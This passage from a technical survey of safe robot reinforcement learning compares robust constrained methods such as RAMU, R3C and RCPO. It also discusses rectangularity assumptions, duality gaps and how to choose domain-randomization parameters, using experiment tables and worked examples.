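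$$\sup_{\beta \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \beta}\big[C_p(\pi)\big] \le d,$$

where each β in the set 𝒰 is a reweighted version of the original distribution. In the terms of optimization theory this is a distributionally robust problem: the averaged budget must hold under the worst distribution in a set. The same equivalence covers reward, with the lowest expected reward in place of the highest expected cost.

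The proof uses the known result that any coherent risk measure, such as the mean, CVaR or the Wang transform with η ≥ 0, equals the highest mean over some fixed set of reweightings. At each state and action, RAMU's weighted target is therefore an ordinary mean under the worst reweighting. Each full update of the critic shrinks the distance between any two candidate critics to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. The worst reweightings across states and actions then combine into one worst distribution β.

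The last step requires rectangularity, the assumption that the worst choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at another. An average of several transition models is itself a transition model, so RAMU's constraint is also equivalent to a worst-case budget over a set of these averaged models. Finding the worst one would normally require solving a second optimization problem throughout training, but RAMU sorts five numbers instead.

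Queeney and Benosman conclude that any policy trained in their framework, RAMU, is guaranteed to be robustly safe, while As and colleagues say it has no formal safety guarantee. Both descriptions have some basis. The theorem guarantees safety for an exact solution, under distributions built from perturbations the engineer chose. It doesn't show that a neural critic trained on five samples finds that solution, or that a real robot's dynamics lie among the blends. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that safety depends on the chosen distribution and risk measure.

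Another limitation of the simple perturbation formula is that it multiplies the observed change, so a coordinate that did not change in training stays fixed in all five alternatives. For example, a robot that stood still on a slope in training does not start to slide in any of RAMU's alternative transitions, however slippery the real slope may be.

### Risk at every transition

RAMU applies its risk measure at every transition, as if the physics changed from one step to the next. For a robot whose physics stays fixed, the calculated cost can be too high or too low.

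RAMU can also overestimate the cost, as it does for a delivery robot whose load is light or heavy with equal probability. With a light load the robot skids at a corner, and with a heavy load it topples on a ramp. Each failure has a cost of 10. Without discounting, the total cost is exactly 10 for either load, so any risk measure applied once over the two loads returns 10. With two equally likely outcomes, RAMU gives the worse one a weight of Φ(0.75), or about 0.77. It therefore adds about 7.7 for the corner and 7.7 for the ramp, for a total of about 15.5. This is too high because it treats the load as if it could be light at the corner and heavy on the ramp.

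RAMU's measure can also underestimate the expected cost. Suppose a robot falls, at a cost of 10, only if it slips on three steps in a row. It slips on every step on a slippery floor and never on other floors, and a fifth of floors are slippery. The ordinary average over floors is 2, and the Wang transform applied once over floors gives about 4.6. RAMU's measure treats the floor as if it were redrawn at each step, so even a risk-averse weight of 0.46 per slip gives only 0.46³ × 10, or about 1. A policy could therefore meet a budget of 1.5 under RAMU's measure but exceed it under the plain average. When an accident requires the same bad physics to persist, risk-averse training of this kind can be less cautious than averaging over whole episodes.

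### The 2023 experiment

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety constraints. In one task, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within a stretch of track. In two others, a two-legged walker has to walk or run without moving its joints too fast, and in the last two, a four-legged robot has to walk or run without bending its joints too far. Each unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode counted as 1 toward a budget of 100.

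The researchers used each method to train five policies per task, with different random seeds, for a million steps each. They then varied one parameter per robot and ran ten episodes per policy at each value. The pole's length ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 around a training value of 1.00, the walker's torso length from 0.10 to 0.50 around 0.30, and the four-legged robot's torso density from 500 to 1,500 around 1,000.

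The experiments compared RAMU with ordinary constrained training in the single training environment, domain randomization over the same parameter that the tests varied, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network trained to maximize cost took over the robot's actions 5% of the time. All the methods used CRPO.

| Method | Safe policies | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
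| RAMU, plain expectation | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform with η = 0.75 | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The share of safe policies covers all tasks and test environments together. Reward and cost are averages across the tested range, relative to ordinary constrained training. No method kept every policy within the budget at every tested parameter value, so none met the budget in the worst case.

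Most of RAMU's gain in safety came from the perturbations alone. The plain-expectation version raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points, and the Wang transform added 6 more. Risk aversion had a larger effect on the size of the costs, cutting the relative average from 0.67 to 0.51. When Queeney and Benosman raised ε from 0.05 toward 0.20 on the two running tasks, policies met the budget more reliably but earned less reward.

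RAMU's reward of 1.08 is relative to policies trained for a single environment and then tested in others, where they may perform poorly, so caution may still have reduced RAMU's reward. The researchers also set the strictness of each task's safety rule so that the basic constrained algorithm lost little or no reward compared with an unconstrained one. Tasks where speed and safety conflict more could give a different result.

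The comparison with domain randomization needs care because the randomized policies trained on only the middle half of each test range. The pole's length, for instance, varied from 0.875 to 1.125 in training. Results on the rest of each range therefore measure extrapolation rather than how well an averaged budget works where the policy has trained.

Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, used the same experimental design and plotted cost at each test value, with the training range shaded. They report that in Walker Run and Quadruped Run, the randomized policies did not reliably meet the budget at values they had not trained on. If the test values were evenly spaced and every randomized policy was safe inside its training range, an overall safe share of 76% would mean that about 52% were safe outside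 it. The 76% therefore probably understates how well the averaged budget worked inside the range.

RAMU, by contrast, had no information about which parameter the tests would vary. This matters in practice because randomizing the wrong parameter left only 55% of policies safe. RAMU was at least as safe as domain randomization in four of the five tasks. Adversarial training did better than RAMU on the two tasks with four-legged robots and worse on the other three, but the adversary has to interfere with the robot during training, which could be dangerous on real hardware.

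### Perturbations chosen to do harm

RAMU's perturbations are random, so some make outcomes worse and others better. Queeney and colleagues instead train a small network to find changes to the next state that raise the predicted cost as much as possible, and a second network to find changes that lower the predicted reward. A limit on the average size of the changes keeps both networks from producing impossibly bad states. As in RAMU, the perturbed states affect only the critics' training.

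The perturbations were much smaller than RAMU's, averaging about 2% of each coordinate's change and never exceeding 4%, but 87% of policies were still safe in the same tests, with a relative cost of 0.34 and a relative reward of 1.06. The differences from RAMU in safety and cost were statistically significant, but the small difference in reward was not. With a stronger adversary, which acted 10% of the time, 88% of policies were safe, but the relative reward fell to 0.95.

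The method's theorem concerns the worst transition model in a set, whereas RAMU's concerns the worst distribution over models. The set contains every model that can be made by moving the training environment's next-state probabilities a limited total distance. This distance is the optimal transport cost that gives the method its name. Under some technical conditions, the worst model in the set has the same effect as shifting each observed next state in the most harmful way the limit allows. This justifies training a network to choose the shifts.

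The same paper shows how much the choice of constraint solver matters. When the researchers replaced CRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the share of safe policies rose from 51% to 62% for ordinary training and from 87% to 92% for their own method. The 11-point gain for ordinary training exceeds the 6 points RAMU gained from risk aversion. With the multiplier, however, ordinary training met the budget in its own training environment only 85% of the time, compared with 97% under CRPO. The researchers suggest that this extra unsafe exploration may explain the slightly better test results.

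### Later comparisons

RAMU has since become a standard baseline, with mixed results. As and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own method, SPiDR, on four tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, but only SPiDR stayed within budget in a simulated race car task. The training simulator used a simplified car model, while the test version added tire forces and detailed motor dynamics. These additions may not resemble a 20% stretch of each observed movement. A real four-legged robot usually fell when running RAMU's policies.

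Ordinary domain randomization exceeded the budget on all six simulated tasks in that study. However, the tests again went beyond the training range, which weakens the evidence against the averaged budget. In one navigation task, for example, joint damping and mass varied in the tests but were fixed in training. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization, but they did not try this.

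In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also sort perturbed cost predictions and give the worse ones more weight, but they train a network to set the weights for each state instead of using a fixed formula. They argue that risk measures such as the Wang transform need careful tuning and handle several sources of noise poorly. Adding their method to existing constrained algorithms improved both safety and control performance under disturbances to observations, actions and dynamics.

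The broadest comparison is the benchmark *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which put 17 robust methods, including RAMU and SPiDR, into one software library and evaluated them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so an engineer cannot choose between these methods by their stated purpose alone.

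## Training for the worst case in the range

A worst-case budget has to hold at every parameter value in the range, so low costs on easy floors cannot make up for high costs on slippery ones. The most direct way to train for it is to give each parameter value its own budget and its own penalty weight on cost.

### One multiplier for each simulator

Suppose the range contains M values, ξ₁ to ξ_M, such as ten levels of floor friction. The problem is then

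$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,\xi_i)\le d \;\;\text{for } i=1,\dots,M.$$

Each simulator has its own multiplier, which follows the usual rule but responds only to that simulator's cost:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i+\alpha\,(C(\pi,\xi_i)-d)\big).$$

The policy trains to maximize average reward minus the sum of the λᵢC(π, ξᵢ).

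With a budget of 25, the earlier policy had costs of 10 on nine floors and 160 on the slippery tenth, which left a single multiplier unchanged. With one multiplier per floor and α = 0.01, the slippery floor's multiplier rises by 1.35 in the first round. The other multipliers stay at zero if they start there, so training now penalizes cost only on the slippery floor. If the new driving style pushes the cost on another floor above 25, that floor's multiplier starts to rise too. Once training settles, a multiplier can stay above zero only where the cost is exactly 25, so the final multipliers show which floors' cost limits are reducing the reward.

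The method needs a separate cost estimate for every simulator. This is easy with 4,000 parallel robots and ten floors, since each floor gets 400 robots. But five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 combinations. The budgets also apply only at the listed values, so a friction level between two of them has no budget.

### R3C

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, found a way to avoid running whole episodes in every simulator. Their method, R3C, stands for "robust return, robust constraint". It treats the task as a robust constrained MDP:

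$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

Here 𝒫 is a set of transition models, and J_p and C_p are the expected reward and expected cost under model p. Unlike the direct form above, this form uses the worst-case reward as well as the worst-case cost.

The robot acts in one simulator only, the one with default physics. At each step the program gives the same state and action to the other simulators in the set and records the next state that each produces. The cost critic then trains toward the target

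$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_C(s')\big],$$

where V_C is the critic's predicted future cost. Mankowitz and colleagues call this update the supremum Bellman operator. If the immediate cost is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next states from three simulators have predicted costs of 10, 14 and 30, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.7. RAMU would have given the other two predictions some weight, but R3C ignores them. The reward critic uses the lowest prediction in the same way. As with RAMU, repeated updates converge to a single answer.

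The multiplier also depends on the critic's worst-case cost estimate instead of an average. A variant called RC is robust only in cost and keeps the ordinary expected reward, which suits tasks where changed physics affects safety far more than performance.

The experiments used six tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, which Queeney and Benosman later used for RAMU. Three tasks involved swinging up a pole on a cart, two involved making a two-legged robot walk, and one involved making a four-legged robot walk. Each task varied one parameter, and training used only three values of it. For the pole's mass, training used 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and testing used nine other values from 0.05 to 0.8.

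| Method | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint only, no robustness | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust in reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| RC, robust in cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| R3C, robust in both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

The researchers modified two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far the average cost per step exceeded the budget, or zero if it did not. The figures are averages over all test values and tasks.

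R3C removed nearly half of the overshoot. Training for robustness in reward alone removed almost none, so a policy that performs well under changed physics is not necessarily safe. However, an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the budget in five of the six tasks, where the budget was 0.1 or 0.115. Mankowitz and colleagues showed that R3C was safer than the alternatives, but not that it stayed within the budget in the worst case.

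Of the 55 test values across the six tasks, 39 lay outside the range spanned by the three training values, including every test value for the four-legged robot's shins and the walker's torso. The averages therefore mostly measure extrapolation, and they don't show how well R3C stayed within the budget inside its training range.

When the walker's thigh length varied, both R3C and RC ended well below the budget, and Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions may be overly conservative. They also explain why the multiplier stayed above zero even though the robot was within budget in its own simulator. The other simulators supplied only single next states, not whole episodes, so the multiplier depended on the critic's predictions about runs that never took place.

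### What rectangularity assumes

R3C's critic uses the simulator with the highest constraint cost separately for each state and action. This calculation is correct only under rectangularity, and it can be very inaccurate for a robot with fixed physics.

Suppose an episode has two steps and the simulator has two settings. Under setting A, step 1 has a cost of 1 and step 2 has a cost of 0. Under setting B, the costs are reversed. A real robot keeps one setting for the whole episode, so its total cost is 1 either way. The critic works backwards, picking setting B at step 2 for a predicted cost of 1, then setting A at step 1, which adds another 1. The total of 2 exceeds a budget of 1.5, so the policy is rejected even though it is safe at both settings. With a hundred steps and a hundred settings, each with a cost of 1 at a different step and 0 elsewhere, the estimate would be 100, while the true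 worst case would still be 1.

Rectangularity combines several assumptions about the physics, some more reasonable than others. One is that the physics may differ between states, which is true of friction in a yard with patches of ice but not of a payload's mass.

Another is that the physics may differ between two actions in the same state. In the earlier example, two robots have a ledge on the left and one has its steering motor wired backwards, so each steering command makes one of them fall. If the worst wiring may depend on the command, every command leads to a fall, and no policy does better than any other. If the wiring has to be the same for both commands, a robot that picks a command by coin flip falls with probability one half whichever way its motor is wired. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call this second, milder assumption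 s-rectangularity. It still allows the wiring to change from state to state.

The last claim is that the physics may change between two visits to the same state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) distinguishes a static adversary, which picks one transition model before the episode, from a dynamic one, which can pick again at every step. The two produce the same worst-case cost for a memoryless policy but can produce different costs for a policy with memory. The paper includes a policy that exactly meets its constraint against the static adversary and violates it against the dynamic one. Even the static adversary can combine setting A in one state with setting B in another, so the two-step policy would still fail against it.

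The worst-case cost over a rectangular set is never below the true one, because the set contains every model in which the physics stays fixed. RAMU's measure, by contrast, can fall below even the plain average. If the worst-case cost over the set is calculated exactly, any policy that passes is safe at every parameter value in the set, though some safe policies may fail.

Without the assumption, finding a good policy is hard, even for a finite list of simulators where a program can easily check a given policy by running it in each one. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that with just two transition models, each fixed for the whole episode, finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that for a finite list of models, even getting close to the best policy is NP-hard. Their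 proof encodes logic puzzles as decision problems, though, and finding a policy for a robot on ten kinds of floor may be much easier.

They also give a small example in which training fails, with three states, two actions and two transition models. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for always taking the second. Gradient training that starts from the second policy and takes small steps never gets away from it. They explain that training can get stuck this way because a small change that helps under one of the models tied for worst can hurt under the other, even when one large change would help under both. The direct form with one multiplier per simulator carries the same risk, so it may miss a safe policy even when one exists.

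### When reward and cost have different worst models

A delivery robot's worst case for reward may be weak motors, which make it arrive late, while its worst case for the safety constraint may be strong motors, which make it overshoot and hit a wall.

With a single simulator, a Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the reward r − λc. In a robust constrained MDP, the reward term may come from the weak-motor simulator and the cost term from the strong-motor one. The combined objective is then not the return of any single simulator, so the standard proofs for Lagrangian methods no longer apply.

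In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) give an example with two models. At one policy, a small change that improves the objective under the first model worsens the constraint under the second by the same amount. The two gradients cancel and training stops, although a quite different policy does better on the combined objective. They prove that the loss from getting stuck can be at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total cost, or about 17% when γ = 0.9.

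A second problem is that strong duality can fail in robust constrained problems. Strong duality means that, for some Lagrange multiplier, the best value of the penalized objective equals the best value achievable within the constraint limit. This holds in ordinary constrained MDPs under mild conditions. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a robust problem with two states and two actions where no multiplier makes the two values equal. They add that a Lagrangian method may still converge to the right policy despite this gap.

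*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, with one fixed model, of what a duality gap means in practice. The constraint limits the expected highest cost in an episode, rather than the total cost, to 0.4. At each step, the policy either stops, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continues, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9. The best memoryless policy that meets the limit stops with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 25.7. But for any fixed multiplier on the cost, the policy that maximizes reward minus weighted cost either stops at once and earns 4, or never stops, earns 80 and breaks the limit. As training adjusts the multiplier, the policy can switch between these two extremes without ever settling on a stopping probability of 0.2.

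In this example, the robot can close the gap by randomly choosing one of the two extreme policies before each episode, with an 80% chance of choosing the one that never stops. Its average reward is then 64.8, and its expected highest cost is 0.4. The chance of reaching a cost of 0.5 in an episode is 80%, the same as for the memoryless policy, but the reward is two and a half times as large. The robot only has to remember which policy it chose. Ma and colleagues cite a proof that considering a different class of policies recovers strong duality for robust constrained problems.

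The epigraph method of the 2024 paper avoids prices altogether. In terms of reward, it works as follows:

1. Guess a target y for the worst-case reward.
2. For any policy, compute how far its worst-case reward falls short of y and how far its worst-case cost exceeds d.
3. Train the policy to make the larger of those two numbers as small as possible.
4. If the result is zero or below, the target is achievable, so raise y. Otherwise lower it, and repeat.

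If the reward lies between 0 and 100, halving the interval ten times locates the best achievable value to within about 0.1. Each training update follows the gradient of only one number, so the reward and cost gradients cannot cancel each other in a sum.

The paper originally claimed that step 3 always finds a near-optimal policy, which would have made this the first algorithm with such a guarantee. An erratum withdraws the claim because one step of the proof is false. The reformulation is correct and the gradient-cancelling example is unaffected, but training in step 3 can get stuck, as the three-state example shows. The method is therefore best regarded as a promising heuristic. On small, randomly generated problems with five budgets, it quickly found a policy that met them all in every setting, while the Lagrangian methods failed in some.

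Unless P = NP, the proof cannot be repaired to restore the guarantee in general. Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2026 that deciding whether some policy meets a collection of robust budgets is NP-hard, even with rectangularity. A single budget is easier to check. Finding the lowest possible worst-case cost is then an ordinary robust MDP, so under rectangularity the engineer can solve it with dynamic programming and compare the result with d.

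### Bounding violations during training

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) calls R3C heuristic. R3C evaluates the policy under the worst model but then improves it with a standard algorithm that doesn't account for how the worst model changes with the policy. For example, once a robot learns to brake gently for ice, its worst floor may become a steep dry ramp.

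Their alternative, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), updates the policy in two steps. The first estimates which model in the set is worst for the current policy's reward and, holding that model fixed, looks for a better policy close to the current one. The second moves the result to a policy that meets the constraint under the model worst for that constraint. This correction is necessary because a bad starting policy may have no safe policy nearby, which would leave a method that requires safety at every step with no policy to move to.

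Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the constraint violation under every model in the set, at every update during training. They also bound the change in worst-case reward. A bound on violation still permits some violation, and the mathematics suggests that the amount could be large. Their analysis rests on a lemma that limits how much worse a new policy π′ can be than the old policy π. In the version for reward, the allowance for error is

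$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)},$$

where D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and ε is the largest expected gain or loss, in any one state, from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and D_KL = 0.01 in every state, the allowance is about 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.01 makes it 14. A violation bound with the same dependence on γ would be too loose to certify a budget of 25.

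RCPO also has to find the worst model. For small problems, gradient descent can do this accurately. For large ones, Sun and colleagues search only within a family of models. One family they propose changes only the probabilities of next states that the training simulator already produces. Many robot simulators are deterministic once ξ is fixed, so each state and action leads to only one next state and there are no probabilities to change. An engineer with such a simulator would have to search over ξ instead.

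Ma and colleagues' algorithm applies CRPO to worst-case estimates, so it doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier or strong duality. Its convergence rate matches the best known rate for ordinary constrained problems, but only if the set of models is small enough. They tested it in a grid world and on a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill, where ordinary CRPO could violate the worst-case constraint.

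### Memory, long-run cost and peak cost

All of these methods train memoryless policies. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that such policies can be strictly worse than policies with memory in a robust constrained MDP, even under rectangularity. Memory gives no such advantage in an ordinary constrained MDP or in a robust MDP without constraints. In their example, the best final action depends on how much of the constraint the robot has already satisfied, which the current state does not show. For instance, a delivery robot may be able to take a risky shortcut in the last corridor only if it has had no collisions so far.

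Their remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. The policy then chooses each action based on the robot's position and the remaining budget, and the algorithm computes the policy backwards from the last step. It needs on the order of |S||A|H⁵/ε² simulated transitions to come within ε of its targets for cost and reward, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this comes to 3.2 billion transitions, before constants and logarithms. A walking robot has continuous joint angles, so its states do not fit in a finite table.

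The guarantee assumes that some policy meets the budget in every episode that any model in the set could produce, not just in expectation, and the algorithm's reward is compared only with such policies. Some common sets allow a small probability of jumping to any state, including the bottom of a staircase. There may then be no policy that meets the budget in every episode, which would leave the reward guarantee with nothing to compare against. Sets that allow only the next states possible in the training simulator avoid this problem, but they leave out any outcome that the simulator never produces.

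*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to long-run average cost per step. Discounting normally makes repeated critic updates converge, so without it the analysis needed a different measure of distance between critics. For a permitted error ε, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴ if some policy meets the constraints with some margin, and as 1/ε⁶ otherwise, so halving the error takes 16 or 64 times as much data. The 2026 hardness proofs do not directly contradict these rates because they deal with discounted cost. The analysis assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy and every model. Like the similar assumption in Chen and colleagues' analysis of domain randomization, this excludes accidents from which a robot cannot recover.

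Mukhopadhyay and colleagues limit peak cost because one severe violation can be catastrophic even if the total cost is small. They train on the larger of two numbers: the worst-case loss of reward divided by a constant β, and the excess of the worst-case peak cost over its limit. An exact solution exceeds the limit by at most ε if β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 1,000. Their experiment with a cart balancing a pole used β = 25 and a limit of 2. If γ was 0.99, the theorem only guarantees an excess of at most 4, so it can't explain why the policy stayed safe.

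In that experiment, the policy trained under randomly varied gravity had a peak cost of zero when tested with larger variations. A policy trained on the same objective at normal gravity also stayed within the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline exceeded it. In a running task with a limit on motor torque, the robust policy again stayed within its limit and earned the highest reward. However, all the policies it was compared with were trained at normal gravity, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the robust critic from the benefit of varying the physics. The paper also does not establish whether the training procedure converges.

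### Caution, computing cost and impossible values

Critics of worst-case training say it produces overly cautious robots. The thigh-length experiment supports this criticism, and the two-step example shows that some of the caution can come from training against physics that no robot could have. The direct form avoids this source of caution because each simulated robot keeps the same ξ for the whole episode, but it loses the efficient calculation that rectangularity allows.

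Caution doesn't always reduce reward. In the changed simulators, R3C got a higher reward than the non-robust methods, whose policies were trained for a single kind of physics and lost much of their performance. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a softer version that averages the reward over the simulators instead of taking the minimum. With D4PG, it had a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, close to R3C, but it did worse when the physics changed a lot. It may be sensible if the engineer expects only moderate differences.

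The amount of computation depends on how a method looks for the worst case. R3C simulates one more transition per step for each extra simulator, which adds little computation with three simulators, but it requires a program that can put every simulator into the same arbitrary state. RCPO has to search for the worst model at each update. In the direct form, the number of simulators multiplies with every new parameter.

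The most serious practical objection is that no policy may be safe at some parameter values. Suppose the lowest achievable cost on one floor is 40 and the budget is 25. With α = 0.01, that floor's multiplier rises by at least 0.15 every round. After 10,000 rounds it is at least 1,500, and tiny cost reductions on that floor outweigh both the reward and the budgets on other floors, even though that floor's budget can never be met. R3C's single multiplier also grows without limit if the worst-case estimate can't fall below d. Similarly, CRPO-style methods would keep trying to reduce cost and never return to improving the reward.

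Before capping the multipliers or removing the floor, an engineer has to know that the floor is impossible and not just difficult. The method of So and colleagues seeks the largest set of parameter values for which a safe policy exists. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that a value is feasible, but a failure doesn't prove it infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. They therefore train a classifier that gives extra weight to the proven successes. Training then mixes ordinary draws with values that no policy has yet solved and values that an earlier policy solved but the current one fails on.

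On difficult cases in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the resulting policies were safe on over 50% more of the parameter values than policies from the best existing method. The problem they solve is simpler than a robust constrained MDP because it has no task reward, so the policy never has to give up progress for safety.

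## Choosing which parameters to randomize and how widely

The training methods described so far take the randomization range Ξ and the training distribution μ as given. To set them, an engineer must decide which parameters to vary, what interval to allow for each, and how to sample the values jointly. How often each combination is sampled affects every kind of budget except the worst-case one.

### Finding the parameters that matter

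Some parameters have no effect on a task. Muratore and colleagues note that the mass of an idealized rolling ball makes no difference, while the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it. They recommend starting with a few parameters, because the time needed to estimate an average over parameter values grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They also suggest varying something visible, such as the size of a body, so the engineer can check that the program changes the values.

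One way to choose the parameters is to train a policy without randomization and then change one parameter at a time until the policy fails. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da et al., 2020) did this with Laikago, a four-legged robot, counting a test as passed if the robot kept its balance for more than 10 seconds. In simulation, the pacing gait tolerated about 20 kg of extra mass and 17 ms of delay. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay is typically under 4 ms, so neither parameter seemed to need randomization. The policies transferred to the real robot without it. However, the real robot carried only 8 kg while pacing before it failed, so margins measured in simulation can be too large.

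For a safety budget, the test used to choose which parameters to randomize should record expected cost. Stronger motors might double the number of collisions without changing the reward, and a test based on reward would then exclude motor strength.

Testing one parameter at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the braking vehicle from the earlier example drives at 6 m/s and has 5 m to stop. On a floor with friction 0.6 it needs 3.1 m. If only the friction drops, to 0.4, it needs 4.6 m, and if only the brakes respond 0.2 s late, it needs 4.3 m, so it passes both tests. With both changes it needs 5.8 m and fails to stop in time.

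Another approach is to start with everything randomized and remove one item at a time. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes such a test for a drifting car, with 100 simulated trials per policy. The fully randomized policy succeeded in 75% of trials. Success fell to 46% without random starting states and rose to 80% without random disturbances, but only the fully randomized policy worked on the real car. The five-point difference in simulation could easily be chance. The simulation also lacked the physics that the disturbances were meant to prepare the policy for.

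In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot that raced down a kilometre-long mountain bike trail. They randomized far fewer parameters than an earlier project with the same robot, but over wider ranges, and found this easier to tune. Randomizing the actuator gains brought no clear benefit in their case.

### Setting intervals from measurements

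System identification means running experiments on the real machine and finding the parameter values that best reproduce the results. Muratore and colleagues point out that the same calculation can estimate the errors in those values, which gives a normal distribution for each parameter.

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, recorded 36 minutes of expert driving with a small race car. They adjusted their simulator until it could predict stretches of 85 consecutive measurements. At the start of each training episode, they multiplied the fitted parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 10%.

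Simulation-based inference estimates a distribution of plausible parameter values from real trajectories. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) gives the example of inferring friction from a run on snow, and warns that the method assumes a well-calibrated simulator. If the simulator does not model soft snow, the friction estimate may include the effect of sinking into it.

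*Physical AI* (2026) notes that no method can separate parameters that produce indistinguishable trajectories. In the braking example, mass cancels out of the stopping distance, so no amount of braking data would reveal the mass.

*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) tuned the distribution to increase reward on the target system rather than to match the simulator to data. The program repeatedly proposed a mean and variance for each parameter, trained a policy, ran it on the target, and used the result to improve the next proposal. The target was a second simulator. For a simulated hopping robot, policies trained on the tuned distribution earned 102% more reward on average than those trained on the default one, and for a walking robot 80% more.

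The choice of distribution therefore matters a great deal, but this procedure is poorly suited to safety. On real hardware, testing each proposal would require running a newly trained policy that might crash. The program also optimizes only reward, so it would drop a rare, dangerous friction value whenever doing so raised reward on the target.

### Offline domain randomization

Offline domain randomization fits the training distribution to a log that someone has already recorded on the real system, so it needs no new trials. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that uses a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. For N logged transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state, the fit solves

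$$\max_{m,\,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)}\big[p(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i,\xi)\big].$$

The expectation is the probability that a simulator with randomly drawn parameters would produce the next state in the log. The fitted Gaussian is the one that makes the logged transitions most probable, and the policy trains on parameters drawn from it.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the log grows, m converges to the true parameter value ξ* and Σ converges to zero. The training distribution shrinks to a single point at the right value. The proof assumes that:

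1. The real system is one of the simulators, with one fixed ξ*, and the logged transitions are independent samples from it.
2. The probability of each next state is bounded and varies continuously with ξ, and the search for m and Σ covers a bounded region.
3. Every logged transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate Gaussian.
4. At the states and actions in the log, only a distribution concentrated entirely on ξ* reproduces the real transition probabilities.

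Under these assumptions, large errors become ever less likely as data accumulates. A fifth assumption, which limits how fast the fit's log-probabilities can change with m and Σ, strengthens the result to convergence with probability one.

Ordinary Gaussian noise violates the third assumption because its probability density has no positive minimum, but Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough for the first result. The second assumption rules out a deterministic simulator of continuous motion unless the engineer adds noise to its predictions.

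The convergence theorems describe the distribution reached with unlimited data. They don't establish how much logged data would be enough for a particular robot, and the paper analyses reward without a safety cost. One of its lemmas also applies to cost. If the fitted and real next-state probabilities differ by at most Δ in total variation at every state and action, then the total over H steps of any signal between 0 and 1 per step differs by at most H²Δ. For this bound to limit the error in total cost to 5 over a 1,000-step episode, Δ could be at most 0.000005. A fit to a robot's log is unlikely to be nearly that accurate.

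### Likely dynamics and dangerous dynamics

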